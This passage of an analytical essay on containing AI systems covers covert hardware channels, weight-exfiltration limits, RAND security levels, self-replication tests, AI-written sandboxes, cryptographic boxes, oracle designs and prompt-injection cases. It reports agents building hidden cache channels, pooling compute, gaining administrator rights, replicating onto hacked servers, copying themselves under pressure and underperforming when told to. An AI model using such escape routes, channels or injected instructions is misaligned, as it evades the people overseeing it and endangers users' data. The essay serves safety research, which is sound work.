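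This is strong evidence against assuming that designers can list every physical route by which information might reach a system. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI could do. The circuits had no aim beyond what the scoring rewarded and did not plan to build a radio. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that there had been "one sudden key mutation". Selection then kept the result because it scored well. The circuits also received signals without sending any.

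A system that plans might know from physics textbooks what the evolutionary process found by trial and error, and it could work towards a radio link deliberately. But the evolutionary process could test each attempt on the real board and get a score immediately. A confined AI might be unable to find out whether anyone had received its signal, which would make it hard to improve on a first attempt.

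According to Bird and Layzell, a device can develop a new sense in this way only if it is in the physical world and its parts have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of influence. Layzell's board met these conditions because he had deliberately dropped the usual rules of circuit design. Conventional digital chips follow those rules, and their circuits push each signal clearly to high or low so that small disturbances do not matter. Software on such a chip cannot rewire the transistors as the evolutionary process did, but it can still change the chip's timing, heat and power use by varying how hard the chip works.

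Bird and Layzell also argued that nothing like their radio could appear in a simulation, because the programmer decides beforehand what can affect what. This counts in favour of Chalmers's simulated worlds, where an AI would find no stray radio waves unless somebody had programmed them. It does not apply to the real computer that runs the simulation.

Babcock and colleagues mention that an AI might turn ordinary components into a radio, but they list this among futurists' more extreme speculations and consider software flaws more pressing. Those priorities still seem right when the AI shares its computer with no other programs. Covert channels become much more practical when the AI's sandbox shares a machine with other people's programs or other agents.

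### Shared machines, and what operators can do

In tests OpenAI ran in 2026, agents in separate virtual machines on shared hardware exchanged test secrets without a network link. OpenAI reported the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* adds that in most tests OpenAI had pointed the agents to the route or supplied a protocol, and that most of the routes were slow.

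The tests are good evidence that agents can use such a route when asked to, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would look for one unprompted, or find it without the infrastructure source code and documentation that OpenAI gave them. A covert channel between virtual machines can also be fast enough to carry a remote login session, as researchers showed with two machines on Amazon's cloud in a 2017 paper cited by Tom's Hardware.

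Operators can narrow a channel, as Lampson suggested, by slowing the programs down or making them run on a fixed schedule. This is most useful for protecting large amounts of data. It helps less with a password or a short message, which may take only a few hundred bits to send. It also uses up computing time, which matters to a company that runs thousands of agents at once.

Operators can also stop sharing the hardware. If an agent has a physical machine to itself, no other program on that machine can detect how heavily the agent is using it. This deals with a whole group of channels without anyone having to list them, but it gives up the savings that lead companies to put many virtual machines on one computer. Separate machines may still share a disk system or a network, and operators usually need some connection to the agent. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus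 modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI's training system has no access to the live internet but is not completely cut off from outside networks, because staff have to run and monitor the experiments.

Monitoring is another possible defence. Software that watches network traffic would miss a signal that never touches the network, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and commands might catch the agent setting up the channel. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company added checks to its monitoring systems to spot models trying to collaborate. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that its test agents found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is OpenAI's account of its own defences, and Diario TI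 notes that outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes.

Finally, a leak needs a receiver. Lampson's tax program had one in its owner, who wrote the program and could build a code into it. An AI trying to get a message out of a locked building may have nobody outside who is listening, or who would know what a change in disk speed meant. Operators can make a receiver less likely by keeping other programs they don't trust off the same machine. This protection is weaker against prompt injection, since the attacker could also run the receiving program. It is weaker still between instances of the same model, because they have learned the same things and might arrive at the same code without agreeing on it first.

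## Limits on the AI's code, copies and computing power

An AI that got a message out through shared hardware would still be running where its operators had put it, under the rules they had set. To become much harder to contain, it would also have to gain more computing power or wider permissions, start another copy of itself, or change its own code or the box's code. People call all of these "escape", but an AI could do one without the others, and each has different obstacles.

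Operators can ration computing power by giving each run a fixed number of processors for a fixed number of hours, but this doesn't limit what several runs can do together. According to OpenAI, agents used their message board to pool the computing power of separate runs during the attack on Hugging Face. The group could have far more computing power than the operators intended without any run exceeding its own allowance. Only a cap on the total, or reliable isolation between runs, would have prevented this.

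Permissions are entries in the operators' software that set who may read a file, start a program or spend money. A stolen password or a flaw in that software can remove these limits at once, as when OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights in July 2026. A limit may also apply to one way of asking but not another. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent to write programs that train small language models to reproduce themselves. When he asked the same model directly for such a program, its provider's content filter blocked the request.

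Starting another copy can be very easy or very hard, depending on where it runs. The weights are already on the developer's servers, so starting a copy there takes only a request that the software accepts, and nothing has to cross the containment boundary. A copy anywhere else needs the weights, software to run them, hardware, and a harness if it is to take actions. Just holding a terabyte of weights in memory would take thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each.

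Hintze points out that a model normally can't read its own weights, so it can't recite them. An agent with access to the computer that stores them could copy them like any other file. Without that access, a model might still transfer its knowledge by training a new model. Hintze tried this with one of the smallest language models available. The new model acquired only part of the original's knowledge, and training it took billions of tokens and days of computing. He considers the method technically and economically infeasible for large models at present.

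To change its own weights, an AI would need permission to replace the weights file, and usually a training run to produce better ones. Its instructions and stored notes also shape what it does, and they are much easier to edit because they are ordinary text. The sandbox is ordinary software too, so a single set of administrator rights might give an AI control of it, along with more processors and more instances. Unlike those three, a copy outside the company normally requires moving a large amount of data.

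### How long it takes to move the weights

Weight exfiltration means moving a model's weights outside the boundary, whether by the AI or a human thief. The transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. The table compares a one-terabyte model (eight trillion bits) with a smaller model of 27 billion weights at two bytes each, and with a 1,000-character message.

| Speed | 1 terabyte | 54 gigabytes | 1,000 characters |
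|---|---|---|---|
| 53 bits a second | 4,800 years | 260 years | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5 days | 0.008 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 0.000008 seconds |

The covert channel whose speed was calculated earlier from the capacity formula is the slowest, but it could still carry a 100-character instruction in about 15 seconds.

Model weights are large files, so developers can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves their systems. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes such limits. Unusually heavy traffic may be a sign that somebody is taking the weights, and the company's security systems can block it. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough that even an attacker with deep access to its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. This work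 also required the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

A limit on the rate of outgoing data has to apply to all servers combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. At a megabit a second per server, a terabyte of weights would be gone in 13 minutes, instead of the 93 days it would take through one server. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would also speed up the theft, because the file would be a quarter of the size.

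A company that sells access to a model also can't set the limit on outgoing data as low as it likes, because its customers need their answers. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over a server and hides the model's weights in those answers. They propose having a second, trusted server repeat a request with the same random choices and comparing the results. Tampering can make the results differ, but small variations in arithmetic can do the same between servers that haven't been tampered with, and an attacker can hide data within those normal differences. For a terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, they estimate that checking would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

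One argument is that a leak lasting months or years may not matter much, because the stolen model could be out of date before the thief has all of it. This is a good argument if the thief wants a valuable product. It is less reassuring if the worry is a dangerous system running with nobody in charge, because an old system can still do damage. Even so, a delay of 200 days gives people a long time to notice the leak.

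Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, improved the check by adding up weak evidence over many answers. Their monitor quickly caught attackers who didn't know the server's random choices, but those who did could sometimes go undetected for all 250 answers in the test by leaking only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their check does not protect small secrets.

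Both checks are designed to detect a server that somebody has tampered with. If the model itself put a message in its answer, the trusted server could produce the same answer, and the comparison would show no discrepancy. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the similar case of a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

A bandwidth limit protects against the quick removal of a large model's weights, but it won't stop an AI from sending out a password, giving instructions to somebody outside or starting more instances on the company's own machines. It also does little to protect the knowledge of how to build such a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that people can pass on some of the methods behind AI systems in a brief conversation.

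### Security levels for weights

To judge whether a limit is tight enough, companies need to know who they are protecting the weights from. The research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which proposes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable group of attackers than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
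|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for reaching the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits enforced by hardware, four layers |
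| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

RAND wrote these levels with human attackers in mind. An AI agent working inside a company resembles an insider, because it already has accounts and a reason to be on the network, so SL3 looks like the minimum for a system whose aims are in doubt. An agent that is also very good at hacking would require a higher level. The levels cover only theft, so a company could reach SL5 for its weights while its agents did harm through the tools it had given them.

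The experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, one reason both sides may have a point is that a limit that hardly affects a model answering in text might cripple the work of researchers who move large files all day.

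In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who had led the RAND study, called for a national programme to reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centres.

Size alone had not kept some models from being leaked. When RAND was writing, it counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of the time had leaked irreversibly.

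### Tests of self-replication

An AI that had obtained its weights would still have to run them somewhere and keep them running. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out, setting up copies on new machines, and staying there. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, an agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network, and the test checks whether a copy can do the same job. The institute runs all the tasks in a sandbox and, where it can, uses simulated banks and cloud companies.

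The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

A score of 60% doesn't mean that a model would replicate in 60% of attempts. If replication took four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, an AI would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection and get past defences that the simplified tasks leave out. Tests of separate steps are better at ruling out replication than at predicting it, because a model that can't do one essential step can't replicate.

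Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026). They told agents to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 81% of the time. Some of the copies in the study went on to make further copies.

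The conditions favoured the agents, because each server had one easy weakness and no further defences. Claude and the other commercial models couldn't transfer their own weights, so they installed a copy of an open-weight model. Only the open-weight models fully replicated themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of runs. The results are still a serious warning, because they suggest that the best agents now have little trouble setting up the copy. The main barriers to a commercial model replicating itself are that it can't reach its weights and that real targets are harder to break into.

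Neither set of tests measures whether a model would try to replicate without instructions. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when put under operational pressure and given access to a cluster. These findings are compatible because the experimenters created the pressure, but agents can also come under pressure in ordinary workplaces.

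Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in deciding what to release. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 protections, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up a release. Hintze writes that current models are so large and expensive to run that people would easily detect one spreading in secret, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. The open-weight model that did best in Air and colleagues' test had only 27 billion weights and ran on a single chip.

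### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of them. The developer can still contain the instances on its own servers, and others can contain the instances they run, but nobody can require them all to do so. Limiting outbound traffic doesn't help either, because an agent can get the weights from a public site. In some of the runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent downloaded the open-weight model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine it was on.

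This also limits how long one company's containment can keep an ability from becoming widely available. The UK AI Security Institute put open models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. The shorter estimate comes from an index of general ability and the longer one from the length of tasks that models can finish alone. The institute suggests that the estimates may differ because smaller developers tune their models to popular tests, or because open models have more trouble with long tasks. The longer estimate seems the better guide here, because escaping containment and staying out would probably be a long task.

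If the lag is still about that long, a company that perfectly contained a dangerous new system would have a few months before somebody else published a model of similar ability. People could use that time to repair the software such a model might attack. By then the company would also have newer systems, and nobody else would have anything like them for a while. Containing a particular system can still be worthwhile after others have caught up with it, because a published model of equal ability may not have the same aims.

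### When an AI writes the code of the box

The assumption that an AI can't change its containment software is easiest to defend when someone else wrote that software. Anthropic reported in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May. That is Anthropic's own count for all its merged code, and the share for sandboxes, monitors and access controls could be higher or lower. But if Claude writes a large part of those, an AI will have shaped its own containment before anyone confines it.

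Hintze's study is a small example. His self-replicating programs ran in a sandbox that cut them off from the network and kept them from starting other processes or reading one another's files. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote both the sandbox and the programs, and ran the experiments, while Hintze reviewed the code and checked the results. This was reasonable for his purpose because the models in the sandbox were tiny and had learned almost nothing except how to reproduce, and Opus 5.5 was not the system he was trying to contain.

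It would matter much more if a company used a model to write the sandbox for that same model or its successor. The model might make mistakes that another instance could later find and exploit, and an instance reviewing the code might miss them because it had learned the same habits. A model with bad aims could also leave a weakness on purpose, without having to break through anything, because the operators would install it themselves. But the more immediate danger is ordinary mistakes, like the flaws in the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July.

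Using models to test containment raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI is investing in automated tests in which its models attack the company's own isolation, and they may well find flaws that people would miss. But the tests depend on the model reporting what it finds. The UK AI Security Institute has confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of models reasoning about underperforming without being told to and found none, but it acknowledges that its monitor might miss some cases.

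The usual reply is that people don't have to write every line if they can check the lines that matter. RAND's measures are consistent with this. At SL3, the code that can access the weights should be simple and use as little outside software as possible. At SL4, whatever remains exposed should be small enough for people to examine thoroughly, often by hand, and hardware should enforce the most important limits. SL5 adds mathematical verification of key hardware components. An AI could even write a program along with a proof that the program follows a certain rule, and a small checker written by someone else could confirm each step of the proof. Who wrote the program would then matter much less, at least for compliance with that rule and to the extent that the proof's model of the machine was accurate.

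This is a good reply for components that are small and seldom change. A device that counts the data leaving a building and cuts the connection when the total reaches a fixed limit is a realistic candidate because people can understand all of it and software can't rewrite it. The reply is harder to apply to a harness that programmers revise every week, or to all the services that the sandboxes depend on. Reviewers have to read those changes as fast as the AI can produce them, and RAND expects the cuts needed at SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience considerably.

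Under RAND's supplier rules for SL5, software should come only from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable source. These rules would also need rethinking in a company where an AI writes most of the code, because software from inside the organisation may come from the system the company is trying to contain. Reviewers would have to check it as strictly as anything from an outside supplier, preferably without using another instance of the same model.

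## What has to pass in and out for a contained AI to be useful

Reviewers can check an AI's work only if it leaves the box, and some writers think this alone defeats containment. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that burying an AI's computers in a dozen metres of concrete would make it "safe, but useless". Developers want cures and new technology from a superintelligence, and these affect the world when people build and use them.

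Their example is an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. To get technology from it that no human could have invented, she will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. In effect, the AI can then act in the physical world through her. This holds even if the AI never persuades her of anything improper, because she could be perfectly loyal and still not know what the machine she is building will do.

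Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people lose the safety of containment as soon as they let the AI affect the world enough to be useful. That seems right if the AI produces a blueprint nobody understands, but wrong if it produces the factors of a large number, which anyone can check by multiplying them. How much safety people lose depends on how much the AI can choose about its output and whether they can check it.

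### Answers that a computer can check

Suppose people ask a contained AI for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. A short program multiplies the AI's answers and shows them to people only if the product is correct. A number has just one set of prime factors, so if the program always prints the smaller one first, the AI can only answer or refuse. If the program also reports at a fixed time, so that the AI can't signal by delaying, the AI has only one bit of influence.

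Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, recommended questions of this kind in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). He warned that if a problem has several valid answers, the AI can influence people by choosing among them. With N valid answers, the choice can carry log₂ N bits. A program with 100 places where either of two instructions would work has 2¹⁰⁰ correct versions. All of them would pass the check, so the AI could hide a 100-bit message in its choice of version.

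Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), describes an inefficient way around this. He imagines a supply of AIs that each care most about being released instead of destroyed. The operators ask one AI for a proof of a given length. They never see what it writes, only whether an automatic checker accepts it. They raise the length until an AI succeeds, then ask another AI for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If that AI fails, the first bit must be 1. They find the remaining bits the same way, so once they know the length, a 1,000-bit proof takes about 1,000 rounds. Each AI has chosen only whether to find a proof.

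This works only if each AI prefers its own release to helping the others. Critics replied that similar AIs might all refuse at the same points, and so steer the operators to an answer that suits the AIs. Christiano thought it would be far easier to make an AI care about its release than to give it good values. He may be right, but the box would then depend on what the AI wants, so it would no longer work "whatever the system tries to do".

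Mechanical checking also covers only what people have written into the requirement. Suppose a sorting program comes with a proof that its output is in order and has the same entries as the original list. The program could still keep a copy of the list, or vary its running time to signal what was in it. The operators can add rules against both, but only if they think of them. For a new drug, the requirement would have to cover everything the drug might do in a human body, and nobody can write that down. So proofs suit mathematics and small programs much better than the cures that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

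In Christiano's own example, which was about as hard as possible, the contained AI would design a second AI and prove it friendly. One critic in the discussion thought people were very unlikely ever to be able to verify an AI built by a hostile superintelligence while still being unable to build a friendly one themselves. Someone replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that the main question is whether people could define friendliness in a formal language at all. Until somebody does, no proof of friendliness can be checked, so the box is more promising for smaller problems.

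### Running the AI in encrypted form

Checking the AI's answer doesn't prevent leaks through the computer's heat or radio emissions. Christiano's cryptographic box deals with these leaks with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

A toy version for addition shows the idea. Someone who wants to add 5 and 7 in secret disguises them as 105 and 207. The computer adds these and gets 312, and the owner, who knows that the disguises came to 300, subtracts that to get 12. Real schemes can do this for any program, including an AI:

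1. The operators encrypt the AI along with whatever information it needs, and keep the secret key well away from it.
2. The computer runs the encrypted AI, whose output is encrypted too.
3. The operators destroy the AI. A checker tests the output while it is still encrypted, and the operators decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether it passed.
4. If it passed, they decrypt the answer. In Christiano's example the answer is another AI, so they run that in encrypted form and decrypt only what it produces.

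Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, so an AI that could send a readable signal through the computer's heat or timing would have broken the encryption. This is a stronger guarantee than blocking a list of channels, and it lets the operators give the AI as much information about the world as they like.

A cryptographic box still assumes that the AI can't break the encryption or get the key. Known schemes depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard for any computer, which nobody has proved. Christiano also notes that the computers using the key may leak it through radiation. The discussion site LessWrong lists work by Lysandre Terrisse, who planned a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy. Terrisse later published a disproof and partial repair of an encryption scheme that was meant to have that property.

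The more immediate obstacle is the amount of computation required. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) estimates that the encryption increases it by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Without more hardware, an hour's work would take between six weeks and 114 years. A company might accept the lower figure for one very important question, but hardly for an agent that repairs software all day.

### Oracles with less to gain or less to say

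A program can't immediately check the answers to most questions people would like to ask. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would eventually get the AI released, the AI can identify that answer, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then always give that answer.

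A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose each answer from a short list that people have already judged safe. For example, it might pick the company whose shares will do best next week, and receive a reward ranging from 1 if that company comes first to 0 if it comes last. The operators have to be right that nothing on the list is dangerous. The oracle must also care only about the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a dangerous message across many answers that look harmless.

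Two oracles could together send a dangerous message that is too long for either to send alone. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. If they get half of the answer from each oracle and can't score either half alone, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break into parts, with people checking each part and rewarding the oracle for it before asking for the next.

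A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If investors trust the oracle, the shares it names may rise because it named them. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Before each question, the operators arrange a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and the operators shut it down before they read the answer. Its reward is

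R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true outcome, o is the prediction, and S is a scoring rule that rewards an honest estimate. One such rule is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a prediction of 6 always scores −4, while a prediction of 8 scores 0 or −16, an average of −8. The oracle does best by giving the average outcome among cases where nobody reads its answer. An answer that would get it released earns nothing, because it earns its reward only when the answer stays hidden.

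Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a public prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because the profit would then be exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned almost perfectly what profits would be if no one saw its predictions, but its public predictions stayed wrong because it wasn't trained to account for their effect.

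That error is harmless or even useful when people want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a prediction of a risk ought to be self-negating, because people will act to prevent the risk. In its version of the oracle, erasures happen only in the imagined world where the system plans.

The counterfactual oracle needs an automatic scoring system that it can't manipulate, and somebody has to find out the true outcome even when the answer is hidden. People who ask whether a treatment works, for example, must be prepared to test it without reading the prediction. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, because the first might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Neither design would contain an AI that wanted its answers to affect the world regardless of its reward.

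### An agent in a sealed room

An oracle answers one question at a time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) extends the idea to an agent that can hold a long exchange with a person. The agent's name is BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence, and "myopic" means it doesn't look far ahead.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives each output a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges, and the agent chooses its outputs to maximize its reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses a button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining exchange earns 0. A new episode starts only when an operator is back inside with the door locked.

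While the door is closed, the agent cannot affect the outside world. By the time the operator can carry out a plan for it, all the rewards it cares about are fixed, so taking over the world would gain it nothing.

Cohen and colleagues propose a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between each layer and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, and can see the screen but can't reach the computer. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining. They also work through exotic channels, such as neutrinos, particles that an operator's body blocks about one of every few years. They worry more about vibration through the supports, which they would mask with noise.

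#### What they prove

The agent learns by comparing world-models, which are hypotheses about what observations and rewards will follow from its outputs. It assigns each a probability, updates these as evidence comes in, and plans each episode using the most probable one. At first it often hands a whole episode to a human mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls to zero and that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, though they expect it to earn far more.

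The safety proof has to deal with a loophole in how the reward is stored. The operator enters a reward, and the computer keeps it in memory that somebody could alter later. One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator typed, and another as the number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence perfectly. An agent using the second model might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the stored number.

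To make the agent favour the first, Cohen and colleagues penalise models for the memory they use during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory gets a starting probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, five extra cells make a model 100,000 times less probable at the start. A model can save memory by leaving the outside world frozen until the episode is over, then working out what happened there with unlimited memory. If the reward depends on how the agent's outputs change the outside world, the model has to work out those changes during the episode, which uses memory.

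They call a model benign if the current episode's rewards don't depend on anything the agent causes outside the room. They show that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

#### What the result depends on

The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true description of the world. Such an agent is impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the agent as a theoretical model for more practical designs.

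It also requires any accurate model that isn't benign to use more memory than the true one. This sounds plausible, since keeping track of a room and the world should take more memory than keeping track of the room alone, but the evidence is thin. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, compare ten simple control tasks and find that programs for larger tasks tend to use wider neural networks, though they don't claim this settles the matter. Two tasks of the same size needed widths of 400 and 1,600, and a smaller task sometimes needed a wider network than a larger one.

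Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem does not bound how long the agent takes to become safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside to make dangerous plans. This argument is reasonable but informal, and it covers the most dangerous period.

Containment here needs both the room and the short horizon. Without the room, the agent could reach the outside during an episode and seize control of its rewards. If it were in the room but cared about later episodes, it could use the operator to prepare for them. Cohen and colleagues define their agent to have a short horizon. Developers who trained a neural network on short episodes would have no guarantee of one, because the network might acquire longer-term aims that happened to earn good rewards in training. Agents that save notes between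 sessions, as many now do, could use those notes to pursue such aims.

The result also doesn't make the answers good, because the agent earns reward for convincing the operator, and a convincing answer may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people could safely learn from such mistakes, for example by asking for the best argument against a proposal in the next episode. In their 2021 paper, they suggest putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides, with both losing if the door opens early. This doesn't fully answer the worry about Alice, because although the agent has no reason to plant a trap in a blueprint, it also has no reason to care if the machine built from it explodes after the episode, unless the operator can spot the fault beforehand.

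### How much an AI could learn from very little

The sealed room limits what goes out much more than what comes in. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists, even without ever observing it, because the operator comes back changed.

Yudkowsky had made a much bolder claim about inference in a story of May 2008, *That Alien Message*. In the story, people on Earth receive a signal from the stars at one bit a second. Within five hours they notice that, after 16,384 bits (512 groups of 32), it has begun to repeat itself approximately. They guess that it is a picture, then see that its horizontal and vertical patterns differ in a way that an ordinary picture's would not. In Arthur Frost's adaptation, *That Alien Message The Animation*, the people, who stand for a contained AI, learn that they are living in a simulation run by less intelligent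 aliens, who stand for us. They study the aliens over millions of subjective years and escape.

In the story, Yudkowsky also wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He didn't say it would believe the theory. The blogger titotal set out to test the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*

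Three frames could not provide much evidence for general relativity. At 30 frames a second they cover about a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple falls roughly two centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are about one part in a billion, so over that distance the two theories differ by less than the width of an atom. Newton's theory is also simpler to write down, and a constant downward acceleration is simpler still. An AI might list general relativity as one of countless possible theories, but it would need other evidence to pick it out. A more intelligent AI can make much better use of the same data, but it can't detect a difference that the data doesn't contain.

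For containment, the subject of the data an AI receives matters more than the amount. An AI could learn almost nothing about a laboratory's staff from a few video frames of an apple, but it could learn a great deal about computers from a programming manual and about people from a shelf of novels. Developers train language models on far more text than that, and cutting off the network when a model runs doesn't remove what it has already learned.

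Some proposals would withhold knowledge from the AI during training. One by Charbel-Raphaël, listed on LessWrong, is to train frontier AIs only on Sumerian texts, from a civilisation that had no computers. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a "behaviorist genie", which would understand materials extremely well but model human minds little or not at all. It might be good at designing a battery but would be much worse at alignment research, which requires knowing what people value. Even if its knowledge excluded humans, its operators could give that knowledge a human context just by asking questions. A useful system also tends to become less ignorant over time, because it can learn something about its operators from every correction they make.

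### When an approved service lets the data out

Companies can't limit most agents to yes-or-no answers or keep them ignorant of people. Instead, they usually let an agent contact only the services on an approved list. Anthropic's 2026 account of its products describes a case where this failed even though the sandbox worked as designed.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, has to contact the company's own service, so that address was on the approved list. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a document could get Claude to send a user's files to someone else's account on the same service. The software checking outgoing traffic let the files through because it treated any approved address as a safe place to send data.

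Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on the list as a grant of capability, because the agent can use every function it can reach at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. If operators approve a website for software downloads, they also approve any uploads and public comments the site accepts. The package service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board is another example. An approved service may also forward requests to services that aren't on the list, which is the problem behind Lampson's transitivity rule.

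Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the credentials of the user's own session. The agent can still use the service, but it can't reach other people's accounts. The check runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's. This applies the approach of the low-bandwidth oracle's list to actions, with people approving specific things the agent may do instead of a whole channel. But they have to know everything a service can do, and the company that runs it may add functions later.

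Harmful instructions can also come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a member of Anthropic's security staff tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send out secret credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 tries. Containment here relied on the model's own judgement, backed by software that looks for requests the user didn't intend, but nothing looked wrong because the user had supplied the request.

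The result is for one prompt, so it doesn't mean that 96% of such attacks would succeed. Anthropic reports that on a test of hidden instructions, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, as did 5–6% of attacks that could adapt over 100 attempts. The model's resistance helps much less when the harmful request comes from the person it is supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked reliably, either by blocking the outgoing message or by keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them.

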